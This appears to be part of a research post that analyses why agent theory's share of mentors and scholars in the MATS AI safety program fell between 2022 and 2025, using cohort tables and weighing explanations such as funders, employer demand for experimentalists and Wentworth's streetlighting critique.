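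Ngo now gives his fellows a lot of freedom, asking only that they try to reach a clear understanding of something interesting. He requires no particular qualifications. One recent project listed in MATS's *Richard Ngo* treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. Another aimed to extend "Löbian" cooperation, in which two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will, to agents that have probabilities instead of proofs.

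Two more of the eight streams are borderline. One studies how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and the other tries to improve AI's reasoning about questions without clear answers, including how AI systems might cooperate without communicating. The remaining four cover AI welfare and the theory of neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, wants a mathematical way to explain why a network behaves as it does.

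MATS doesn't give the number of fellows in its theory or empirical track, so their relative size is uncertain. If each of the eight theory streams took two or three fellows, the track would have 16 to 24, including four to six with Demski or Ngo. Counting streams would overstate theory's share, because some empirical streams are much bigger. In the summer 2026 "megastream", many mentors shared one application, and dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects to the fellows. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS scholars.

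## How far the share fell under different counts

MATS changed its research categories too often for its own labels to show a trend in agent theory's share, so measuring the trend requires classifying each mentor. Two classification rules give a low and a high count of agent theory mentors.

Under the narrow rule, a mentor counts if the main agenda they offered scholars in that cohort was a formal or conceptual theory of agents. Abram Demski would clearly count for his stream on trust between agents, but it started too late for the table below.

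The broad rule adds people associated with the five borderline kinds of work and a few others whose research was partly agent theory. It classifies each person rather than each stream, so Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger count in every cohort, even after their scholars had turned to experiments. The resulting share is therefore close to an upper limit for agent theory.

Grouping mentors by what they were best known for gave seven agent theorists in winter 2022–23, but the narrow rule is stricter. Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Andrew Critch count only under the broad rule, because a theory of agents was not clearly their main agenda. Richard Ngo was a borderline case that winter, but he meets the narrow rule in summer 2025, when he offered coalitional agency as a topic.

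### The cohort table

The table marks whether each row uses an announced list of mentors or a final count, because the two can differ a lot. An announced list names the people the organisers expected to mentor when they invited applications, such as the 15 mentors SERI MATS (2023) announced for summer 2023. A final count covers the mentors who took part. The second-to-last column gives a share of scholars only where MATS has published information to base it on.

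| Cohort | List | Mentors | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Scholars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 (trial) | Announced | 1 | 0 | 1 (100%) | – | SERI |
| Summer 2022 | Announced | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) | – | SERI |
| Winter 2022–23 | Announced | 17 | 4 (24%) | 12 (71%) | – | SERI |
| Summer 2023 | Announced | 15 | 2 (13%) | 5 (33%) | – | SERI MATS |
| Winter 2023–24 | Announced | 17 | 0 | 4 (24%) | – | *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* |
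| Winter 2023–24 | Final | 23 | 1 (4%) | 8 (35%) | 8% in agent foundations | Rocket and colleagues |
| Summer 2024 | Announced | 24 | 0 | 4 (17%) | – | MATS |
| Summer 2024 | Final, names incomplete | 40 | at least 3 (7.5%) | at least 7 (17.5%) | at least 2% | MATS |
| Winter 2024–25 | Announced | 38 | 1 (3%) | at least 4 (11%) | 13% in "agency" | MATS |
| Summer 2025 | Final | 57 | 1 (2%) | 7 (12%) | 9% in "agency" | MATS |

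For winter 2023–24, the broad count consists of Vanessa Kosoy, Hubinger, Turner, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld (cooperative AI), Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet (singular learning theory), and David Dalrymple (provable safety). For summer 2025, it consists of Ngo, Hubinger, Turner, Michael Dennis, Fernando Rosas, Lewis Hammond (cooperative AI) and Rajashree Agrawal (formal verification). The final broad count for summer 2024 includes all four borderline mentors on the announced list, on the assumption that they all took part.

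The announced lists seem nearly complete for the early cohorts. MATS had supported 26 mentors by the time applications opened for winter 2023–24, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. The lists up to summer 2023 name 25 different people, and the missing person could be the unannounced seventh mentor of summer 2022. Later lists are less reliable, as the paired rows for winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 show.

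For summer 2025, MATS reports 57 mentors, but its list of projects credits only 45 people. Since every scholar presented a poster, the other 12 were probably co-mentors. Dividing by 45 instead of 57 would leave the narrow share at 2% and raise the broad share to 16%.

### The two winters

The narrow rule counts four of the 17 mentors for winter 2022–23, or 24%. They are John Wentworth, Kosoy, Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar. Soares took at least one scholar, Thomas Larsen. Ngo took nobody past the training phase, and leaving him out would make the narrow share 25% and the broad share 69%. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom MATS also supported that winter although he wasn't on the announced list, took nobody past that phase either.

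A year later, only one of 23 mentors (4%), Kosoy, counts under the narrow rule, but 8% of the cohort's 63 scholars, or about five people, worked on agent foundations. Both figures can be right because mentors had different numbers of scholars. The average was 2.7 per mentor, so if all five worked with Kosoy, her stream was nearly twice the usual size. That is plausible, since MATS allocated places unequally and she was one of only seven returning mentors. She recorded *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* for "my MATS scholars of the Winter 2024 cohort", so she had more than one. MATS may also have counted some of Oesterheld's scholars under agent foundations.

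Counting joint supervisors separately also lowers theory's share of mentors. Four of the 23 mentors came from one research group at New York University and offered a joint stream. Counting them as one mentor would reduce the total to 20, the other figure that Rocket and colleagues give for the cohort. Kosoy would then make up 5% of the mentors, up from about 4%.

### Fewer theorists or a bigger program

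A field's share can fall because its mentors leave or because the program adds mentors in other fields. If the number of theory mentors goes from t₀ to t₁ while the total goes from n₀ to n₁, the share falls by a factor of

(t₀ / t₁) × (n₁ / n₀).

Between the two winters, the narrow share fell by a factor of 5.4, mainly because there were fewer theorists. Their number fell from four to one, while the total number of mentors rose by a factor of only 1.35, to 23. If all four theorists had been among the 23, their share would still have been 17%. For the share to fall to 4% with all four still there, MATS would have needed about 92 mentors.

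Dilution did not contribute to the fall at first, because the announced roster shrank from 17 mentors in winter 2022–23 to 15 in summer 2023. Agent theory's share would have risen to 27% if its four mentors had all stayed, but Soares and Kosoy were not on the summer list. Kosoy returned the following winter, by which time Wentworth and Hebbar had also gone.

Growth mattered much more later on. By summer 2025 the narrow share had fallen by a factor of 13 since its peak, because the number of theorists had fallen by the same factor of 4 and the program had grown by a factor of 3.4. If all four theorists had stayed as the program grew to 57 mentors, their share would have been 7%, so growth alone would have removed about 17 of the 22 percentage points lost. If the program had stayed at the original 17 mentors with only one theorist, the share would have been 6%, so departures alone would have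 removed about 18. Since either change alone would have produced most of the fall, it makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of it to each.

Under the narrow rule, there was one agent theory mentor in each of winter 2023–24, winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, while the total number of mentors rose from 23 to 38 to 57. The share fell from 4% to 2% only because the total grew. The mentor was a different person each time (Kosoy, then Michael Cohen, then Ngo), so no stream carried over from one of these cohorts to the next.

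Under the broad rule, the program's growth contributed more to the fall in share over the whole period than the drop in the count did. The count fell from 12 in winter 2022–23 to eight a year later and seven in summer 2025, a factor of 1.7 overall, while the program grew by a factor of 3.4. But some of the people the broad rule adds had moved towards experiments by then, so the count understates the loss.

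### Changing the rule and the starting cohort

The narrow counts are so small that adding one disputed mentor can double them. Oesterheld's work on forecasting is close enough to agent theory that someone could reasonably include him. That would give two of 23 mentors (9%) in winter 2023–24. Adding Max Kleiman-Weiner would give 5% the following winter, and adding Dennis would give 4% in summer 2025. Anyone who includes these three should probably put Armstrong, Gorman and Critch back as well. The peak would then be 41%, and the fall would be about as steep.

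The broad share depends heavily on Turner and Hubinger, who mentored in many cohorts and whose streams changed the most. Without them, it is 59% in winter 2022–23, 26% in winter 2023–24 and 9% in summer 2025.

Under the narrow rule, the fall is largest when measured from winter 2022–23, when agent theory's share peaked. Measured from summer 2022, the share fell from 17% to 2% under the narrow rule and from 50% to 12% under the broad rule. The trial's only mentor was Hubinger, so agent theory's share there is 0% under the narrow rule, which leaves no fall to measure, and 100% under the broad rule. Neither figure is much use as a baseline.

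### Counting scholars and projects

MATS hasn't published the number of scholars in each stream for winter 2022–23. If the four agent theory streams were of average size, they had about 14 of the 58 scholars (24%), and the fall to 8% a year later was smaller than the fall in agent theory's share of mentors. The streams could have been smaller than average, but the share of scholars fell unless all four together had no more than four scholars. Kosoy's stream alone had several, so the share very likely fell.

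By MATS's labels, agent theory made up 8%, then 13%, then 9% of scholars in later cohorts, but the last two figures cover the wider category of agency, so they don't show that its share held steady. If Cohen had two or three scholars in winter 2024–25, they were 3% or 4% of the cohort. The four agent theory scholars of summer 2025 were also 4% of their cohort, and Ngo's two were 2%.

Theory's share that summer looks slightly larger when counted by projects instead of scholars. The nine agency posters were 13% of the 71 posters on MATS's list, but their authors were 9% of the scholars. Each agency poster had a single author, while many of the experimental ones had two or three. The four agent theory posters were 6% of the list.

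Counting only papers gives agent theory a much lower share in the early period. MATS lists eight papers for its winter 2022–23 scholars, the cohort with the most theorists, and only the one on forecasts that influence events uses the methods of agent theory. None is about natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism or sharp left turns, because the streams on those topics mostly published their work as forum posts.

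Forum posts, by contrast, fit a rise in agent theory between the summer and winter cohorts. Six research posts from 2022 link to SERI's announcement of that year's summer program. They cover subjects such as training goals for language models and auditing games for interpretability, and none is agent theory under the narrow rule. The four research posts that link to the winter announcement are all on typical agent foundations topics. These posts are far too few to estimate a share, and participants did not have to link to the announcement.

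A count by mentor also misses theory done in other streams. Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues wrote a formal paper on agents that reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. They extended multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent a game as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, to cover agents with incomplete information. Jack Foxabbott was a MATS fellow. MATS listed his co-author Francis Rhys Ward under evaluations in summer 2024, and neither rule includes Ward. A mentor in interpretability or oversight could also have supervised a theoretical project in any cohort, including the early ones.

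### When the share rose

Both the number of agent theorists and their share of mentors rose at first. Under the narrow count, they went from one of six announced mentors (17%) in summer 2022 to four of 17 (24%) in winter 2022–23. However, the summer program had a seventh mentor who was not announced. If that person was an agent theorist, the summer share was two of seven (29%), and the share fell that winter even though the number rose. The broad share rose either way, from at most four of seven (57%) to 71%.

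Between summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, the broad count rose from five mentors to eight, but its share hardly changed, rising only from 33% to 35%. The eight included people working on singular learning theory and provable safety, topics that no mentor on the summer list covered.

Under the narrow rule, agent theory's share of mentors rose a second time in summer 2024, by a smaller amount, from one of 23 to at least three of 40. Two of the three shared a scholar, so the amount of research probably grew less than the number of mentors. Only two of the roughly 90 scholars are known to have worked on agent theory, and it would have needed eight to exceed its 8% share from the previous winter.

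## What drove the shift

A good explanation of agent theory's decline at MATS has to cover why its mentors left in 2023 and why they weren't replaced. The main possible causes are funders, employers, the interests of applicants and mentors, and the research itself.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because most of them would have moved research toward experiments on current models over the same few years. But they differ on who would have turned down agent theory, and when.

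### What funders wanted

Funders probably weren't the main cause of the shift. There is little sign that in 2023 MATS turned away theorists it wanted, or that theorists had trouble paying for their work. According to Ryan Kidd, MATS rejected only about two people who offered to mentor that summer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both MATS and John Wentworth's later research, so at least one of the program's funders was willing to pay for agent theory. MIRI, which employed Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar, wasn't short of money.

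In winter and spring 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including funders, senior researchers and heads of organisations, about which kinds of researcher the field needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues ("yams" is a forum username), reported the results that May. Funders of independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a small number of promising existing directions, and fewer speculative new agendas.

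The agendas of MATS mentors were one example of promising existing directions. In early 2023, a grant applicant who wanted to study sharp left turns could name two MATS mentors with that interest, but a year later there were none. If funders looked to MATS for promising agendas while MATS looked to funders for money, each stream that closed would have made it harder to start another.

Outside grants also affected who could stay. In winter 2023–24, MATS treated funding from another organisation, typically the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, as important evidence when it chose scholars for the extension. It admitted 36 of the 50 applicants. A theorist whose proposal struck a grantmaker as too speculative could miss out on the grant and have a weaker case for the extension. The overall figure doesn't show whether theorists did worse than other scholars.

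Kidd says MATS made its own selections, but in 2023 he looked for funders who would support more speculative bets, which implies that the program would have been at least a little more speculative with different funders. Agent theory might not have gained from that, because cyborgism was also a speculative bet.

### What employers wanted

yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Connectors define research agendas by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but contribute most by managing people and projects. Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner were among the examples of Connectors, and Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda were among the Iterators.

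| Kind of employer or work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies mainly wanted Iterators because they had a long list of experiments to run. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's ideas, so they had little use for another person with a big idea. Universities also mainly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did. In the comments, yams said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors 2% or 3% of the new hires.

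Agent theorists' prospects were even worse than this suggests, because most Connectors can also design and run experiments. yams and colleagues believed there were "few opportunities" for theorists whose work doesn't assume that advanced AI will resemble current systems. Their definition of technical AI safety also favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments. A reader objected that mathematics is technical whether or not it involves experiments, and suggested calling the study's subject "prosaic" instead. This criticism is fair. The study is good evidence about who was hiring, but it mostly leaves out the people who might have made a case for agent theory.

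Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants, since a new agenda may need a new organisation. yams replied that the team had deliberately said little about founding new organisations.

MATS nevertheless decided to favour Iterators, because it could identify and train them more easily and place them in existing jobs. It also thought Iterators with enough experience would often do well in Connector roles. yams and colleagues recommended treating MATS as a residency for Connectors rather than a bootcamp, because judging them on short-term results would hold back their development.

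This is the clearest statement that MATS would favour experimental researchers, but it came too late to explain the main fall. MATS was already down to one agent theory mentor under the narrow rule when the interviews began. The demand could be older than the study, and the new policy may have made it harder for agent theory to recover. But that effect is uncertain, because MATS accepted prospective agency mentors at close to the average rate in winter 2024–25.

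Scholars' career plans were similar to what employers wanted. Before the career fair in winter 2023–24, 23 scholars said which organisations they would most like to meet, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Kidd said this was because most of the cohort worked on agendas whose leading teams were at such companies. A reader suggested that the influence probably also ran the other way, since people who want to work at those companies have a reason to choose the subjects the companies study. The reader added that MATS had chosen the mentors and influenced the choice of scholars, so it was partly responsible for the cohort's interests.

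### What applicants and mentors wanted

In 2024, Kidd published the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors who had applied for that summer or the following winter. Interpretability was the most popular subject in both groups.

The staff planned to reduce interpretability's share of places even though it was popular with applicants. They were evidently willing to go against applicants' preferences when they thought a subject had too many places. They could also have gone against those preferences to protect places for agent theory, if they had wanted to and had found the mentors.

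The 2024 figures are also weak evidence of what caused the fall, because people interested in agent foundations had less reason to apply by then. Vanessa Kosoy was the only agent foundations mentor on the final list for winter 2023–24, and she required advanced mathematics.

A lack of interest among newcomers doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since there was no general shortage of applicants for conceptual work. yams and colleagues noted that many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs while few organisations wanted to hire any, and they worried that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. Not all of these applicants would have wanted to do agent theory, and fewer could have proved theorems for Kosoy.

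Mentors were much scarcer. These fields are small. Shallow Review, for example, estimated that at most ten people worked full-time on natural abstractions in 2025. Some of those people are too junior to mentor, and others don't want to. In a field of that size, MATS can end up without a stream if two or three senior people have other plans.

### "Reverse MATS"

In a 2023 dialogue, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three people interested in agent foundations discussed the shortage of experienced researchers. They assumed the field was valuable and asked how to strengthen it. One thought a useful mathematical theory of agency was within reach, mainly because so few people had spent much time looking for one. He wanted many people with different expertise to try, hoping a few would discover something important.

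They asked one another what they would do with two capable staff and $500,000. One suggestion was "Reverse MATS". In MATS, senior alignment researchers help newcomers, whereas in this program a newcomer who had read a lot about alignment would become a research assistant to an experienced academic in a field such as complexity science or information theory. The two would look for a connection between that field and alignment, which might lead to a new research agenda.

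The assistant would be useful because outsiders can easily miss some points that are obvious to people in alignment. For example, a trained model doesn't necessarily have the goal that its training rewarded. An academic who hadn't thought of this might spend years on a research program that any regular LessWrong reader could have told them would fail.

Another participant agreed about the problem but doubted that junior researchers should be central to the solution, and wanted workshops and conferences where academics could see how their expertise applied. The proposer conceded that academics with no previous link to alignment would be hard to persuade, since there was no good introduction that made a common-sense case for basic research on agency. The proposer mentioned Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, as someone who probably already had a related subject and some interest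 in alignment. Murfet became a MATS mentor that winter, which showed that academics from outside the field could become theory mentors, though his subject is learning rather than agents.

The participants also disagreed with some readers about how closely the research should be tied to AI risk. One participant had seen people become too absorbed in puzzles about agency to connect them to alignment. A commenter replied that the field needed more of those people because nobody yet knew what the right basic concepts were, and that Darwin and Shannon had done open-ended work before they arrived at their theories. Another commenter compared agent foundations to climate science, whose researchers often hope to reduce the harm from climate change but work on understanding the climate.

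Because the participants had set out to discuss how to build the field, they said little about which technical problems recruits would work on. This matters for their proposal because, as one of them said, academics have to believe that a problem is interesting and that their existing methods can solve it. Kosoy had a long list of such problems, but Soares's team at MIRI had spent most of a year looking for good ones, and more money or more places at MATS would not have made them easier to find.

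### Why experiments attracted people

A newcomer can run an experiment on a language model within days and learn something from the result. If this quick feedback was an important cause of the shift, some theorists should have switched to experiments even though nobody had turned them away. Turner did so while keeping his place at MATS, and Thomas Kwa moved to interpretability after a disappointing year of theory.

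This did not require better language models. Turner's early experiments used a small maze-solving network and GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Newer models mattered more for Nina Panickssery's work on Llama 2, which Meta released during the summer 2023 program. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after SERI had announced its most theoretical roster, so the timing is consistent with better models driving the shift. But it is equally consistent with several other explanations, because FTX collapsed the same month and MIRI began turning towards policy the next year.

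According to the talent study, someone with proven technical ability can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly if they have a problem to work on and a supportive community. A Connector has to read widely and argue with many experts, who have little time to spare, and may produce almost nothing while training. Many Connectors who start from ideas about superintelligence also build theories of AI risk that experiments can't yet test.

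Iterators are also easier to select. A program can compare their papers, code and scores on a timed programming test. Most interviewees thought identifying a strong Connector takes several experts and long conversations, usually over weeks. MATS relied heavily on selection because its research phase lasted only ten weeks, and it preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there".

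The program's short length fits the growth of experimental work at MATS, but it can't explain the change by itself, because the program was just as short when it had more theory. Over time, newcomers had more useful experiments to do, and several theorists saw how little a few months of theory could produce. As the program grew, the staff also had more applicants to compare, so tests they could mark quickly became more valuable.

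### Wentworth's explanation

Wentworth thinks the whole field has moved towards problems that are too easy. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob both join MATS after studying computer science. Alice works on how to extract the knowledge a model contains, makes no progress after a few months, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other. He gets some modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but whether it has made anyone safer is hard to measure. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field work on problems like Bob's. Wentworth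 acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

He also thinks researchers "flinch" when they notice the hard part of a problem and can't see where to begin. They go back to something easier and then justify the choice, for example by saying the easier problem will help with near-term AI.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree. He had tried to train people himself and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

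Some careers fit his selection model closely. Peter Barnett studied sharp left turns at MIRI, made little progress and moved to technical governance, much like Alice. But careers would look the same if agent theory is intractable for now and people are right to leave it. The selection model explains how a field could drift towards easy problems for bad reasons, but it doesn't show that this field did.

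The recruitment argument is weaker as an explanation of what happened at MATS. The early cohorts, which had the most agent theory, already drew on an effective altruism reading course. Recruitment could explain the fall only if scholars' technical skills declined afterwards, and Wentworth gives no evidence that they did. Rocket and colleagues reported that in winter 2023–24, when little agent theory was left, 28% of scholars had or were working towards a PhD, and another 30% had or were working towards a master's degree. Degrees are only a rough measure of skill, and Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree, but these figures don't fit his picture of typical undergraduates very well.

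A later reviewer similarly wrote that Wentworth was wrong about MATS scholars' technical background. The reviewer also argued that much of the supposed streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that the field was growing every year and still included many agent foundations approaches. Leo Gao, whom SERI had announced as a mentor for summer 2022, pointed out that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

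Even some people close to agent theory had reservations. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised as a place where people were making progress. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought it silly to dismiss most other research. He thought that work on supervising AI through debate was vitally important, and that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influenced policy far more than deeper science. Another reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve alignment directly.

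One commenter suggested a cause that Wentworth hadn't mentioned. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it more or less admitted defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach would fail too. Most of the theory mentors had left MATS before MIRI announced its new strategy, but Soares's earlier doubts could already have discouraged newcomers who respected his judgement.

### Whether coding agents are changing the demand

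Most of the arguments for favouring Iterators depend on the need for people to write the code and run the experiments. AI systems can now do much of this work. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman updated the 2024 study for MATS by interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers got much more out of coding agents because they could recognise badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone had to rewrite later.

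These are forecasts, and demand for Iterators had not yet fallen. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but had the impression that AI companies now wanted someone between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least an Iterator with excellent judgement about what to study.

Agent theorists might not benefit much even if the forecasts are right. A company that wants someone to choose experiments for its coding agents probably doesn't want a theorist who doesn't run any. The new study also describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, while the old one emphasised links between theory and experiments, so the two may not measure demand for quite the same people. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Kidd, research management stands out as hard to fill,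 and that is work for Amplifiers.

MATS introduced a theory track in 2026, perhaps partly because of the expected demand for people who can set agendas. Or MATS may simply have had enough money and mentors to support more kinds of work.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The loss of agent theory mentors has the strongest evidence, because the rosters show it and MATS rejected so few people in 2023. But it doesn't explain why those mentors left or why so few others offered to mentor. MIRI's loss of confidence is a good explanation for why Soares and Hebbar left, but Wentworth's reasons are unknown. The program's growth is equally well established, and it further reduced agent theory's share in the later cohorts.

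There is also good evidence that experiments offered faster progress. Several people who tried both kinds of research described the difference, and the staff's choice of mentors can't explain Turner's change of method. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a few people explaining their own decisions.

Employers' preferences are the next best-supported explanation. MATS documented and acted on them, but only after most of the decline. The case for funders is weaker. Kidd acknowledged their influence, but it is hard to identify an agent theorist whom MATS lost because of a funder. Applicants' interests have even less support as an explanation, since many people wanted to do conceptual work. Flinching is the hardest to test, because it happens in researchers' heads and Wentworth expects them to deny it.

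The available evidence isn't enough to separate the influence of funders, employers and MATS's own staff. Kidd said the staff largely agreed with the funders. For the 2024 study, MATS chose whom to interview and combined their answers into a consensus without attributing any view to a person or organisation. When all three groups preferred experimental work, any one of them could have been enough to keep agent theory small.

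Agent theory's slow progress is also hard to separate from its lack of support. A field with few results attracts less money and fewer mentors, and then produces results even more slowly. MIRI comes closest to a test, because it had money, experienced researchers and many years to work on the subject, and its leaders still became pessimistic. This suggests that more support alone would not have been enough, at least for MIRI's approach. It is weaker evidence about Kosoy's agenda, which produced some of its strongest results after MIRI had changed course.
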